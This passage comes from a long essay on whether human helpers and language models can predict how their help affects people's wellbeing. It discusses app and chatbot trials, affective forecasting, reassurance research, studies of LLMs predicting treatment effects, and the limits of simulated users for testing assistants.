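| Missing from the main follow-up | 26% with the app, 30% without (week 6) | 35% with the chatbot, 31% without (day 7) |
| Main benefit | More positive mood at six weeks (d = 0.33) | Less distress at seven days (d = 0.70) and about a month (d = 0.26) |
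| Funding and interests | No funder named; two authors work for the company, and a third advises it and owns shares | No funder or interests stated |

The Flourish results show why the comparison group matters. Positive mood among students with the app rose by only about half a point in six weeks, on a scale from 0 to 36. But it fell by 1.3 points among students on the waiting list as the term went on, so the estimated effect was about 1.7 points. Without the waiting list, the app would have seemed to make almost no difference to mood. Students with the app also reported less loneliness and a stronger sense of belonging, but there was no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

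These gains are small and somewhat uncertain. Cachia and colleagues tested whether the difference between the groups grew on eight main measures of wellbeing. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the app had no effect. With eight tests, a common correction for chance findings requires a p-value below about 0.006, and the smallest was 0.020. The correction may be too strict, since the measures overlap and nearly all moved in the app's favour, but an independent team should repeat the trial before anyone relies on its results.

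The overit trial shows the value of a longer follow-up. After a week, distress had fallen by 9.2 points on a 48-point range among people who used the chatbot, and by 3.7 points among those who did not. After about a month, the falls were 9.8 and 7.3 points. The chatbot's users had kept their gains, but the others had improved too, so the difference between the groups shrank from 5.5 points to 2.5. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway. A few weeks of less pain are still worthwhile, but a developer who stopped measuring after a week would have greatly overestimated the lasting benefit. They also cite a study of 12 single-session programmes for depression, in which nearly all the programmes helped immediately but only two still had an effect after four weeks.

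Among people in the trial who completed the first follow-up, 15% of the chatbot's users and 32% of the comparison group reported no fall in distress. Without the comparison group, the 15% might look like a worrying failure rate.

Neither trial can separate the effect of the chatbot's method from the effect of having something attentive to talk to, because the comparison groups got nothing similar. The overit users also saw a "breakup recovery score", which may have influenced their later answers. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to drop out, the benefit is smaller than it looks. On average, the participants' relationships had ended almost 18 months earlier, so the result may not apply to someone whose relationship has just ended.

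### Can anyone test a general assistant this way?

A medicine stays the same during a trial, but an AI model may be replaced before its trial ends. Cachia and colleagues ran their trial in autumn 2024 with GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. By the time they reported it in 2026, developers had released several newer generations of models.

Supporters of testing reply that developers should run small trials continuously instead of one large trial at the end. For example, a company could withhold each update from a randomly chosen 1% of users for three months and compare them with everyone else. This fits how software companies already work, but it measures the effect of each update, not the effect of having an assistant at all. It can also miss small losses that add up. If ten updates each lower wellbeing by 0.3 points, most will pass the stopping rule above, but together they lower it by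 3 points. To detect this, the company would need to keep some people on an old version for years, or compare users with people who have no assistant.

A general assistant also has no single purpose or dose. Darcy argues that regulators should judge a health tool by its intended use, but someone might use the same assistant to fix a spreadsheet and to discuss a divorce. Averages over all users can hide the effects of the more personal conversations. If 5% of users ask for help with a quarrel and lose 4 points as a result, the overall average falls by only 0.2 points, too little to trigger the rule above.

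The developer can deal with much of this by randomising within one kind of conversation. When users ask for an angry message, the assistant could write it straight away for half of them and first ask the other half what it is for. This would give a fairly clear answer to a narrow question, but it would leave out the friend, who never agreed to answer a questionnaire. To measure effects on other people, researchers may need to randomise whole workplaces or colleges, as MYRIAD did with schools.

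People also choose how much to use an assistant, which makes the dose hard to control. In the Flourish trial, only 43% of students kept to the recommended two days a week throughout. One solution is to randomise who is encouraged to use the assistant. Suppose an invitation raises the share of people who use it from 40% to 60%, and the invited group's average wellbeing ends up 0.4 points lower. The invitation changed the behaviour of only 20% of people, so the estimated effect on them is −0.4 / 0.2, or −2 points. This assumes that the invitation affected wellbeing only by changing whether people used the assistant.

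Consent is harder to settle, because users who open an assistant to write a difficult message haven't agreed to be in an experiment on their wellbeing. Supporters reply that when a company releases an untested update to everyone, it is also experimenting on its users, but without a comparison group to learn from. This is a good reply when the company doesn't know which version is better, but it doesn't justify giving people a version the company already suspects is worse, which is another reason to have a stopping rule. The reply also doesn't cover the questionnaires, since asking people about their depression creates sensitive records that an ordinary update doesn't.

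A company could recruit volunteers and tell them what it is testing. Volunteers may differ from other users, and someone in a crisis is unlikely to sign up. Protecting their privacy also makes the results somewhat less accurate. Cachia and colleagues chose not to collect usage records from the app's servers, so they relied on students' own reports of how much they used the app. For most questions about average effects, this loss of accuracy seems acceptable.

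Testing requirements can also fall on the wrong companies. Darcy, who has a commercial interest, says that US approval for clinical tools is prohibitively expensive, while companion apps that promise to relieve loneliness aren't covered by the medicines regulator because loneliness isn't a diagnosable disorder. That would give companies a reason to avoid making health claims, since they could then avoid testing. A regulator could instead base the requirements on what people use a product for, which would also cover general assistants.

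Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, argues in the same American Academy publication that studies showing chatbots reduce loneliness measure the wrong thing. She says good therapists try to build a capacity for relationships, and don't necessarily aim for the patient to leave a session feeling better. McCord's findings on Cabot's programme give her some support. The groups didn't differ in general life satisfaction, so a researcher who had measured only that would have missed the differences in work and health. Turkle's argument is a reason to measure more than mood, including people's relationships. It isn't much of a reason to stop measuring, unless the capacity she has in mind has no effect that researchers could observe.

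Even with a very good testing programme, the assistant would still have to judge individual cases. A trial might show that, for most people in a quarrel, asking what the message is for works better than writing it. But the woman's friend may have exploited her for years, which would make her an exception, and the assistant would have to work out whether that is so.

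## How well people foresee the effect of their help on others

To tell whether the woman is an exception, an assistant has to foresee how its help will affect her in particular. The four views disagree about whether anyone can do that. They also disagree about whether people's approval of help tracks the good it does them later, how far the effects of help spread beyond the conversation, and how to weigh a rare severe harm against a common small benefit. It makes sense to look at foresight in human helpers first, because they have had much longer to practise than any AI system and psychologists have often compared their predictions with what happened.

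### Predicting one's own feelings

The approval view relies on the woman's own prediction of how she will feel, which psychologists call an affective forecast. According to *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005), people usually predict correctly whether an event will feel good or bad. For example, they expect a root canal to be unpleasant. But they tend to overestimate how strongly an event will affect them and for how long, an error called the impact bias.

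In one study, students predicted how happy they would be a year after a housing lottery assigned them to a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. They expected the assignment to make a large difference, but a year later the two groups were almost equally happy. Academics similarly overestimated how much being denied tenure would affect their happiness five years later, and other people overestimated how much a break-up would affect theirs in the second month afterward.

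Wilson and Gilbert give two main causes. The first is focalism, which means concentrating on one event and forgetting what else will be going on. Football fans who imagine a defeat don't think about the car repair or the deadline they will also face that week, and their forecasts become more moderate when a researcher asks them to consider such things. The second is immune neglect, which means failing to foresee how well one will cope. In one experiment, people who failed to get a job were less upset ten minutes later if a single interviewer had rejected them than if a whole panel had, because one person's judgment is easier to dismiss. People did not predict this difference.

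Because of how people cope, a harm that seems worse than another can fade sooner. For example, an insult from a close friend seems worse than one from a stranger, but Wilson and Gilbert suggest that people may get over the friend's insult sooner because they have more reason to come to terms with it.

Most actions have both good and bad consequences, so a person who knows which are which can still get the sign of the total wrong by misjudging their sizes. Suppose that a month later, the angry message will have added 6 points to the woman's total through relief and subtracted 18 through damage to the friendship, which makes the −12 of the original example. Tonight she is thinking mostly about the relief, so she estimates it at 18 points and the damage at 9. Her forecast is +9, so she makes the wrong decision even though she knows that relief is good and losing a friend is bad.

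Some of the impact bias may come from how researchers ask their questions. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) point out in *Accuracy and Artifact* that a typical study asks people to imagine an event, such as an election victory, and then predict how happy they will be in general. Having just pictured the victory, many people instead predict how happy they will be about it. After the election, the researcher asks how happy they are in general without mentioning the election, so their predictions and later answers are about different things.

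Levine and colleagues questioned 394 students who favoured a candidate in the 2008 US presidential election, three weeks before the vote and again one to three days after it. Each time, half the students were asked about their feelings in general and half about their feelings regarding Barack Obama's victory. The researchers also studied exam grades and pooled the results of earlier research. They concluded that people accurately predict their feelings about an event, and overestimate them only when they are asked to predict their feelings in general and the later question doesn't mention the event. Making the first question clearer reduced the error.

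Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted them and misclassified some of those they included. The dispute is mostly about how intensely people feel about an event. Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate an event's effect on their general mood, partly because of focalism.

The distinction between how people feel about an event and how they feel in general matters when following up an assistant's users. Levine and colleagues describe a diary study in which people's daily moods were no worse a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than a few months before, although they felt intensely anxious, sad and angry about the attacks when asked. Similarly, the woman may truthfully tell a developer that she bitterly regrets sending the message, and just as truthfully give answers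 on a general wellbeing questionnaire that leave her score almost unchanged.

### Imagining and asking

Predicting how something will affect somebody else also requires finding out what is on their mind. The usual advice is to imagine yourself in their place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley described this strategy to 336 people in *Perspective Mistaking*, and 68% expected it to make judgements more accurate.

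The researchers then ran 25 experiments in which participants read emotions from faces and postures, tried to spot fake smiles and lies, or predicted which films, jokes and activities a partner or a stranger would like. Some participants were told to adopt the other person's perspective. This did not reliably help on any kind of task, and across all the experiments it made people slightly less accurate (d = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.32 to −0.13). They tended to rely less on their own point of view, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. Couples also often agree, so one partner's own opinion is a fairly good guess at the other's.

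The last experiment, with 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average, added the option of asking. One partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree or disagree with 20 statements of opinion. One group of predictors used whatever strategy they liked. A second group first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it, and a third spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

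| | Any strategy | Imagined the partner's day | Asked about every statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predictions and real answers | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Answers predicted exactly, out of 20 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| Answers they thought they had predicted exactly | 12.6 | 13.5 | 14.8 |

The people who had asked did better on the test, as expected, because they had already heard most of the answers. The bottom row shows that they were barely more confident than those who had not asked. Confidence had no detectable relation to accuracy in this experiment, so a helper's sense of having understood someone was almost useless for judging whether they had.

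Asking has limits too. Two more groups asked about only half of the statements and improved only on that half. This was to be expected, because Eyal and colleagues had chosen statements that were unrelated to each other, but it means that five minutes of questions gave people particular facts about their partner and no general insight. The partners were also reporting opinions they already held. The woman can tell an assistant that she is furious and what her friend did, but she can only forecast how she will feel in a month. Asking therefore improves a helper's knowledge of someone's present state much more than it improves predictions of a reply's effect.

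### Kindness that pleases more than the giver expects

Helpers sometimes overestimate their effect and sometimes underestimate it, so they can't correct their forecasts by shrinking every one. Kumar and Epley, in *A Little Good Goes an Unexpectedly Long Way*, recruited visitors at an ice rink in Chicago and gave each a cup of hot chocolate, which they could keep or give to a stranger. The 75 who gave it away predicted the stranger's mood on a scale from −5 (far worse than usual) to 5 (far better). On average, they predicted 2.73, and the strangers reported 3.52. The givers also rated how "big" the gesture was at 3.8 out of 10, while the strangers rated it 7.

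In another experiment, described in Scientific American's *Kindness Can Have Unexpectedly Positive Consequences*, people predicted quite accurately how much someone would enjoy a cupcake received simply for taking part in a study. When the cupcake was an act of kindness, the givers' predictions were too low. This suggests that people underestimate the effect of their kindness because they think about what they are giving and overlook the warmth that comes with it.

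In an earlier experiment, business students performed 192 kind acts of their own choosing, but the researchers heard from only 66 recipients. That could have biased the result if grateful people were more likely to reply. At the rink every recipient answered, which rules out that bias. But they reported their mood right after an experimenter told them that someone had given up a drink for them, so politeness may have raised their scores. The results also don't show whether anyone still felt better a month later.

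Kumar and Epley argue that people hold back from kind acts because they underestimate how much these acts mean to recipients. An assistant that learned from human helpers how people respond to kindness might also be too reserved. But users may care less about warmth from a program that gives up nothing to provide it.

### Why the same help can suit one person and hurt another

A helper who knows exactly what a kind of help does on average can still be wrong about a particular person. If the help raises wellbeing by 2 points on average, and its effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, it will lower wellbeing for about a third of people, and a helper who relies on the average will wrongly expect them to benefit.

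The same help can affect people differently, partly because it also implies something about the person receiving it. An offer to rewrite an email may be a relief to someone writing in their third language and an insult to someone who is proud of their prose, even though the offer looks the same to the helper.

Even loving support may make people feel worse. The psychologist Niall Bolger and his colleagues had law graduates preparing for the bar exam and their partners keep daily diaries. They reported in 2000 that examinees who noticed emotional support from their partner tended to become more anxious and depressed. Shrout, Bolger and colleagues later studied the timing of such effects in 312 law graduates. Their paper, *The Effects of Daily Support Transactions During Acute Stress*, notes an exception for "invisible" support, which one partner gives and the other doesn't notice. Support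 counts as invisible when the partner's diary records giving it and the examinee's diary records receiving none.

The kind of support also matters. *The costs and benefits of practical and emotional support on adjustment* (Shrout, Herman and Bolger, 2006) analysed diaries that 68 law graduates and their partners kept in the month before the New York bar exam, and found benefits for examinees whose partners reported giving practical help. Cooking dinner doesn't suggest that the examinee is failing to cope, whereas saying every evening that it will all be fine might, and it also brings up the exam.

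The support in these diaries was not randomly assigned, however. Partners presumably offer more comfort when they see trouble coming, and someone having a bad day may be more likely to notice that comfort. Researchers can adjust for the previous day's mood, but not for everything a partner picks up on. The pattern is plausible and may well be partly causal, but it does not justify confident advice to hide one's support.

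An assistant could hardly hide its support, since the user sees nearly everything it does. Secret help would also conflict with Anderson and colleagues' demand that an assistant state its aims. But an assistant could still give practical help without commenting on the user's stress. If a user asks for a covering letter the night before a deadline, the assistant can write a good one without mentioning how stressful the situation must be.

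### Praise that people can't believe

Self-help books often recommend repeating positive statements about oneself. Wood, Perunovic and Lee (2009), in *Positive self-statements*, tested whether this works for people with low self-esteem. In their survey of 249 students, described in National Geographic's *The peril of positive thinking*, most thought such statements helped. Students with low self-esteem generally agreed, but were more likely to say that the statements sometimes made them feel worse.

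The researchers then had 68 students write down their thoughts for four minutes. Half of the students with high self-esteem and half of those with low self-esteem also told themselves "I am a lovable person" each time a doorbell sounded, every 15 seconds. Compared with similar students who had not repeated the statement, those with high self-esteem felt better and those with low self-esteem felt worse. In another experiment, with 116 students, those with low self-esteem felt worse when they considered only how the statement was true than when they could also consider how it was not.

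Wood and colleagues explain this by proposing that people reject a claim that is too far from what they believe, and that rejecting it reminds them of the gap. National Geographic reports a related finding by Norbert Schwarz, who asked people to recall times they had been assertive. Those asked for 12 examples rated themselves as less assertive than those asked for six, apparently because they struggled to think of 12. An exercise meant to encourage people can therefore backfire if it asks for too many examples, even if it works with fewer.

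The main result may not be true. Flynn and Bordieri (2020), in *On the failure to replicate past findings regarding positive affirmations and self-esteem*, repeated the experiment with about 225 people. They found no difference in mood or self-esteem between those who used the affirmation and those who did not, regardless of participants' usual self-esteem. A second study, with 237 people, also found no difference, but it compared affirmations with writing about one's values, so it is weaker evidence on whether affirmations do harm.

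The original experiment had only about 17 students with low self-esteem in each condition. That gave it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, which would be a very large effect for four minutes of self-talk. If the first replication had divided its participants evenly, it could have detected a difference about half that size. It could have missed a smaller harm, but anyone who now predicts that praise will hurt an insecure person is relying on a weak result.

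### Reassurance that wears off

Reassurance is a better-supported case, and one that assistants must often encounter. *Responses of consecutive patients to reassurance after gastroscopy* (Lucock, White and colleagues, 1997) followed 60 patients whose doctor had looked into their stomach with a camera and told them there was "nothing seriously wrong". Worry fell markedly straight afterwards. But among patients who had scored high on a health anxiety questionnaire beforehand, it rose again within 24 hours and remained at the higher level a month and a year later. Patients with medium scores generally kept the benefit, and those with low scores had not been very worried to begin with.

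The doctor and the patients had agreed about whether he had reassured them, so a rating collected in the clinic would not have shown the problem. The questionnaire did predict who would relapse, so a helper who measures the right thing beforehand can foresee some of the variation between people.

The relief may fade partly because of how people remember reassurance. *Biased perception and recall of reassurance in medical patients* (1998) offers preliminary evidence that very anxious patients perceive and remember reassurance differently from others, a difference that lasted at least a month. *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient* reports that anxiety among cancer patients in remission fell briefly after a consultation, whatever kind of reassurance the doctor gave, and that some kinds preceded a rise in anxiety over the following weeks.

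Clinicians suspect that reassurance can also keep anxiety going. In interviews for *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder said they asked for reassurance in response to intrusive doubts and found it hard to resist asking. Each answer brings relief, which encourages the person to ask again, and they never learn that the doubt would have passed without an answer.

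An invented example shows how this could mislead a helper. A man worries every evening about a harmless mole, and his worry rates 60 out of 100. Reassurance lowers it to 30 for that evening, but it is back at 60 the next. Without reassurance, it fades by 3 points a day.

| Evening | Worry with nightly reassurance | Worry without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 |
| 11 | 30 | 30 |
| 21 | 30 | 0 |
| Total over 21 evenings | 630 | 630 |

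The man is right when he says on the first evening that reassurance helped. But over successive evenings, the total harm cancels the total benefit after three weeks, so a shorter follow-up would wrongly show a net benefit.

The studies don't establish that reassurance does harm. Lucock and colleagues showed that the relief was short-lived, but they had no comparison group of patients who weren't reassured. In the study of cancer patients, doctors may have given certain kinds of reassurance mostly to those who were already getting more anxious. Everyone whose test is clear also needs to be told so honestly the first time. Reassurance is more doubtful when someone asks the same question for the tenth time, because a tired friend might refuse to answer but an assistant can answer at any hour.

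### What follows for the four views

For the approval view, the results support deferring to people about their present feelings and opinions, which even a partner of ten years guesses badly. They give less support to deferring about consequences, since the woman is likely to misjudge how much the quarrel will affect her general mood. But nothing here shows that an outsider would judge this better, so it isn't yet a reason to overrule her. Late approval can also be misplaced because, as Wilson and Gilbert note, people who don't notice their own coping sometimes credit an outside agent for their recovery. This may partly explain why so many men thanked Cabot's counsellors for help that had no detectable benefit.

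Developers who want assistants to aim at long-term wellbeing need to predict how large an effect will be as well as whether it will be good or bad, and people find the size hardest to predict. The findings therefore favour training on measured outcomes over training on raters' predictions of them, unless language models turn out to predict much better than people do. The results from the gastroscopy patients give this view some support, because a questionnaire completed in advance identified those for whom the usual comfort would not last.

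The main argument for limiting influence is that its effects are unpredictable, and the reversals in this research strengthen that argument. The hot chocolate study supports the opposite argument. A helper who holds back whenever the effect is uncertain will miss benefits it has underestimated, and won't hear complaints from the people who would have enjoyed them.

Testing is most useful when people predict effects poorly, but the work on self-statements shows how much testing a reliable answer can take. One small trial found that they harmed a vulnerable group, and a larger trial did not. Detecting differences between groups also takes many users. If a developer needs 800 users to detect an average effect of 4 points, it needs about 3,200, half of them anxious and half calm, to detect a 4-point difference between the effects on the two groups.

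## How well language models foresee their effect on people

People often misjudge how their help will affect others, but a language model might do better. Its training data contain more accounts of quarrels and reconciliations than anyone could read in a lifetime, along with much of the research on what helps. How well it forecasts depends on the task. It might be asked to identify what a user feels while typing, predict how well the user's life will be going in a month, or predict how much a particular reply will change that. A model can do well at the first two tasks and still fail at the third.

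Suppose three women ask for an angry message, and a model correctly recognises that all three are angry. It also predicts their wellbeing scores a month later from their health, work and friendships, but takes no account of how the assistant replies. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Anna | Beth | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score, whatever the reply | 44 | 60 | 77 |
| Real score with the message | 38 | 61 | 79 |
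| Real score without it | 50 | 60 | 74 |
| Real effect of the message | −12 | +1 | +5 |
| Predicted effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model's predicted scores are off by only 3 points on average, although the real scores range from 38 to 79. But it does not predict that the message will lower Anna's score by 12 points. The model can predict scores accurately and still be useless for predicting effects because the women's scores differ from each other much more than one reply changes any of them.

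### Recognising what someone feels

Language models have done well on written tests of emotion for some time. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) gave several models a test that asks which emotion a described situation would produce. GPT-4o scored 80%, compared with 71% for 118 psychology students. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all got perfect scores on stories about misunderstandings, bluffs, white lies and persuasion, but the human comparison group was children. Results varied more on Seeing Emotions in the Eyes, a picture test on which GPT-4o averaged about 83%, students 67% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%.

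All of these models are outdated, and newer ones probably do at least as well with text. The tests are easier than a real conversation in one respect, because each item has an accepted answer. The woman may be angry, ashamed and afraid of losing her friend at once, and may have mentioned only the anger.

A model can also register an emotion without reflecting it much in its reply. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) studied this in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity could tell which of ten emotions a passage described 64% of the time, compared with 55% for a classifier using only the words and 10% for guessing. The internal representations of the model's replies matched the user's emotion only about half as closely as the user's own words did. The match weakened most for fury and became stronger for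 gratitude. This shows that recognising a feeling and responding to it are separate steps, but not that the replies were bad, since a calm reply to a furious person may be exactly right.

Predicting how someone will feel next is harder than identifying how they feel now. *Hi-EF* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset for this task, built from 3,069 exchanges in television shows. A model gets two clips of context and a third that shows one speaker's emotion, and must predict how the other speaker will feel in the fourth. Because each scene happens only once, the data can't show how the second speaker would have felt if the first had said something different. An assistant needs to know this when choosing between replies.

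### Predicting how someone's life is going

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) is the largest recent test of the second task. In September 2026, six models predicted how satisfied 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories were with their lives, on a scale from 1 to 10. For each person, the models received a profile from the World Values Survey that covered such things as age, work, family, trust in others and recent hardship, but left out the answers about happiness and life satisfaction. Powdthavee then compared the predictions with people's own ratings.

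All six models got the general relationship between income and satisfaction right. Each step up a ten-step income scale went with 0.22 more points of satisfaction among real people and 0.24 to 0.28 more in the predictions. The predictions also varied more among poor people than among richer ones, as real satisfaction does. But the models understated how much satisfaction differs among people with similar incomes. The standard deviation within income groups averaged 2.17 points in the survey, and in the predictions it ranged from 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna (60% too small) to 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash (24% too small).

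Much of this follows from how prediction works. The variation in life satisfaction has two parts:

total variance = variance between the averages of different types of people + average variance within each type.

A forecaster that gives everyone the average for their type reproduces only the differences between types. If the facts in a profile account for a quarter of the variance, the standard deviation of the predictions will be half the real one, since √0.25 = 0.5. Ordinary regressions, which predict an outcome from a weighted sum of a person's characteristics, also compressed the spread in Powdthavee's data. The language models were told to give the answer each person would most likely give, which probably contributed to the compression too.

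Predicting the average helps keep errors small, but it hides the people an assistant most needs to notice. Suppose satisfaction in a group averages 7 and follows a bell curve. About 560 people in every 10,000 would score 3 or lower if the standard deviation were 2.2, but fewer than one would if it were 0.9. Powdthavee found that the models could roughly identify which income groups contained the most very dissatisfied people, but often got their number wrong. In the quarrel, a model that predicts the average would treat a woman with an exploitative friend like any other woman who has fallen out with someone, unless her message indicated a difference.

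More detail about a person should help, but it hasn't solved the problem yet. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a study that found "digital twins", models that imitate particular people, don't yet reproduce those people's views.

Powdthavee also tried something closer to the third task. He gave Claude Sonnet 5 the profiles of 2,000 people, varying only each person's income across all ten steps. Predicted satisfaction rose by 0.15 points per step. The model's predictions differed by more, 0.26 points, between people whose incomes really were a step apart, so part of that gap apparently came from other differences between them. This pattern is sensible, but the survey can't confirm the 0.15 figure because it didn't change anyone's income. Researchers need experiments to check forecasts of change.

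### Predicting what an action will change

The best-known favourable result comes from a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. GPT-4 simulated people's answers with and without each intervention, and the difference between the two was its predicted effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as high as that of human forecasters.

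A correlation shows whether larger predictions go with larger effects, but it ignores scale. If the real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. *Nature* has since published a version of the study, and the economist Steve Bickley reports that GPT-4's predicted effects were also about twice as large as the real ones. He adds that combining the model's forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone. An assistant that doubled every effect would still choose the best reply, but it would be too willing to annoy someone for a small benefit.

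In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated foreign-policy experiments, mainly with GPT-4o. One experiment tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. The simulations matched the human results in all three experiments on individuals, and got the direction right in five of six comparisons between groups that discussed their decisions. They sometimes got the size of an effect wrong. The biases tested are well known, so the model's training data probably included many descriptions of them.

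These results are good evidence that models can predict some effects on people. But most participants read a short text and answered questions about it, which is closer to rating a reply than to experiencing its effects over a month.

Two other studies from 2026 are less encouraging. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or nothing. Three language models simulated each participant's beliefs, support for climate policies and willingness to do a tedious task to get trees planted. Li and Ji compared the models with two regressions, which had the advantage of learning from real participants' answers.

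| Average error, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| In predicting a person's answers | 24.3–26.1 | 23.0–23.7 |
| In predicting the effect of an intervention | 8.7–9.4 | 4.3–4.4 |

The models predicted answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors about effects were twice as large. Making the answers more realistic often made the estimates of effects less accurate. When Li and Ji showed the models the real answers of six similar people, their predictions of individual answers improved, but their estimates of effects got worse in eight of nine cases. For tree planting, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8 points to 44. Another prompt, which made the models reason from a person's values and beliefs to their behaviour, improved eight of the nine effect estimates, but a developer who chose prompts by how realistic the answers looked might well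 have rejected it.

The models also overestimated how much people act on their beliefs. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with effort on the task among the real participants, compared with 0.39 in answers simulated by GPT-4o-mini. An assistant with the same fault would predict that a woman who agrees she should wait until morning will actually wait. This fault can't fully explain the models' errors, because the reasoning prompt raised the correlation to 0.75 and still gave the most accurate predictions of the effects.

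*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of whether people in Sweden and rural Ghana would get vaccinated against COVID-19. In the held-out part of the Swedish trial, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on related experiments and surveys predicted changes of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o, with no extra training, predicted a rise of 4.2 points, but its training data may have included the published results. GPT-4o also predicted a rise of 5.7 points from another Swedish intervention that had almost no effect.

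The researchers then trained the four models on a fifth of each trial's participants. Most of the predicted vaccination rates became realistic, but the predicted effects mainly copied chance differences in that small sample. In the Swedish trial, the models' typical error across five interventions was 2.3 to 3.0 points, while a forecast of no effect was off by 2.3. Even a perfect forecaster could have been off by up to 3.5 points because of random variation in the trial. So the models showed no skill at predicting effects, but the trial was too small to rule it out.

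Batistoni and colleagues also report a real case like the example of the three women. They scored individual predictions by the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, so answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Missing an effect of 5 percentage points changes that score by only about 0.002. A model can therefore score very well on individual predictions while missing the effect that the trial was set up to find.

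Neither study provides much evidence about wellbeing or about the best current models. Li and Ji used lightweight versions of older models and studied only climate change. Batistoni and colleagues used GPT-4o and four smaller models, and studied only vaccination. They acknowledge that models trained on large collections of experiments can now predict new people's choices in familiar tasks quite accurately. Realistic answers don't show that a model can predict effects, so a developer who wants to know whether it can has to test it on effects.

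Trusting several models when they agree isn't safe either, because they can share the same errors. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) had six models estimate how people in 12 countries had answered 60 survey questions. All six shared 58% of the variation in their errors, so disagreement between them couldn't reveal it. Much of the shared error was the same in every country and cancelled when two countries were compared, just as an assistant's misreading of the woman cancels when it compares two replies to her. But among the comparisons precise enough to judge, 64% were still wrong by more than ten percentage points. Excluding the 20% on which the models disagreed most reduced this only to 55%.

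### Simulated users

Developers already rely on such predictions when they have a language model play the user. Simulated users cost little and can run for as long as needed, so developers use them to test assistants and sometimes to train them, as in the hindsight method, which simulated shoppers' purchases. Both uses assume that a simulated user reacts to a reply much as a real user would.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven user simulators with about 1,000 real conversations in which people were trying to get something done. The simulated users gave much more positive feedback, expressed more joy and volunteered more about themselves. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while six of the seven simulators wrote at least twice that. GPT-5.2 wrote about 2,100 when it played a user with a detailed background. A user who explains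 the problem fully and is pleased with the answer is easy to help, so an assistant will look better in tests with simulated users than it does with real ones.

Simulated users who are easily pleased also make it harder to tell a good reply from a poor one. Suppose one reply satisfies 60% of real users and another satisfies 40%, but they satisfy 95% and 93% of simulated users. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 2, and the developer needs more than 20 times as many conversations to detect it. If the simulated users are also too similar to each other, as in Powdthavee's data, the test will include too few of the unusual people a reply might hurt. A set of typical users might contain none of the 2% who got harmful encouragement in the earlier experiment on user feedback.

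*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) comes closest to testing the third task on recent models. Huang took real conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs, gave several models the conversation up to that point, and had them write the user's next message. Huang then measured how often those messages disputed what the assistant had said.

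| Who wrote the next message | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |

The last column matters most for an assistant deciding whether to disagree with someone. For GPT-6 Luna, disagreeing made no difference. The other three models got the direction right, but all pushed back too often. The Claude results cover only about 200 conversations, compared with about 1,800 for the two GPT models.

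These simulators were harder to please than real users, which seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. But Huang chose conversations in which the assistant had taken a side on something the user believed, whereas Liu and colleagues studied ordinary tasks. Since simulated users can be either harder or easier to please than real ones, a developer can't correct the error by assuming they are always slightly too easy to please.

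When GPT-6 Luna played the user, it objected more often when the assistant was wrong. After a challenge, it pushed back 21% of the time when another model judged the assistant's position correct and 49% when it did not, compared with 19% and 24% for real users. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, whereas GPT-6 Luna explained what was wrong with it.

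This is a problem for tests of sycophancy, because the main worry is a user who is wrong and insists, and a simulator that mostly objects to the assistant's mistakes will rarely behave that way. It could also distort training. An assistant that practised on GPT-6 Luna would learn that telling the woman she may be misjudging her friend provokes no more resistance than agreeing with her, when a real woman would probably resist more.

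Huang tried to fix the simulator by giving it examples of real users' replies in similar situations. It then pushed back about 24% of the time, which is closer to the real rate, but its reactions still didn't depend on whether the assistant had agreed or disagreed. Li and Ji had also found that answers became more realistic without a better estimate of what changes them. Huang's evidence is limited because the assistant's stance wasn't assigned at random, a language model classified the messages, and the main results leave out users who stopped replying.

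### A direct test

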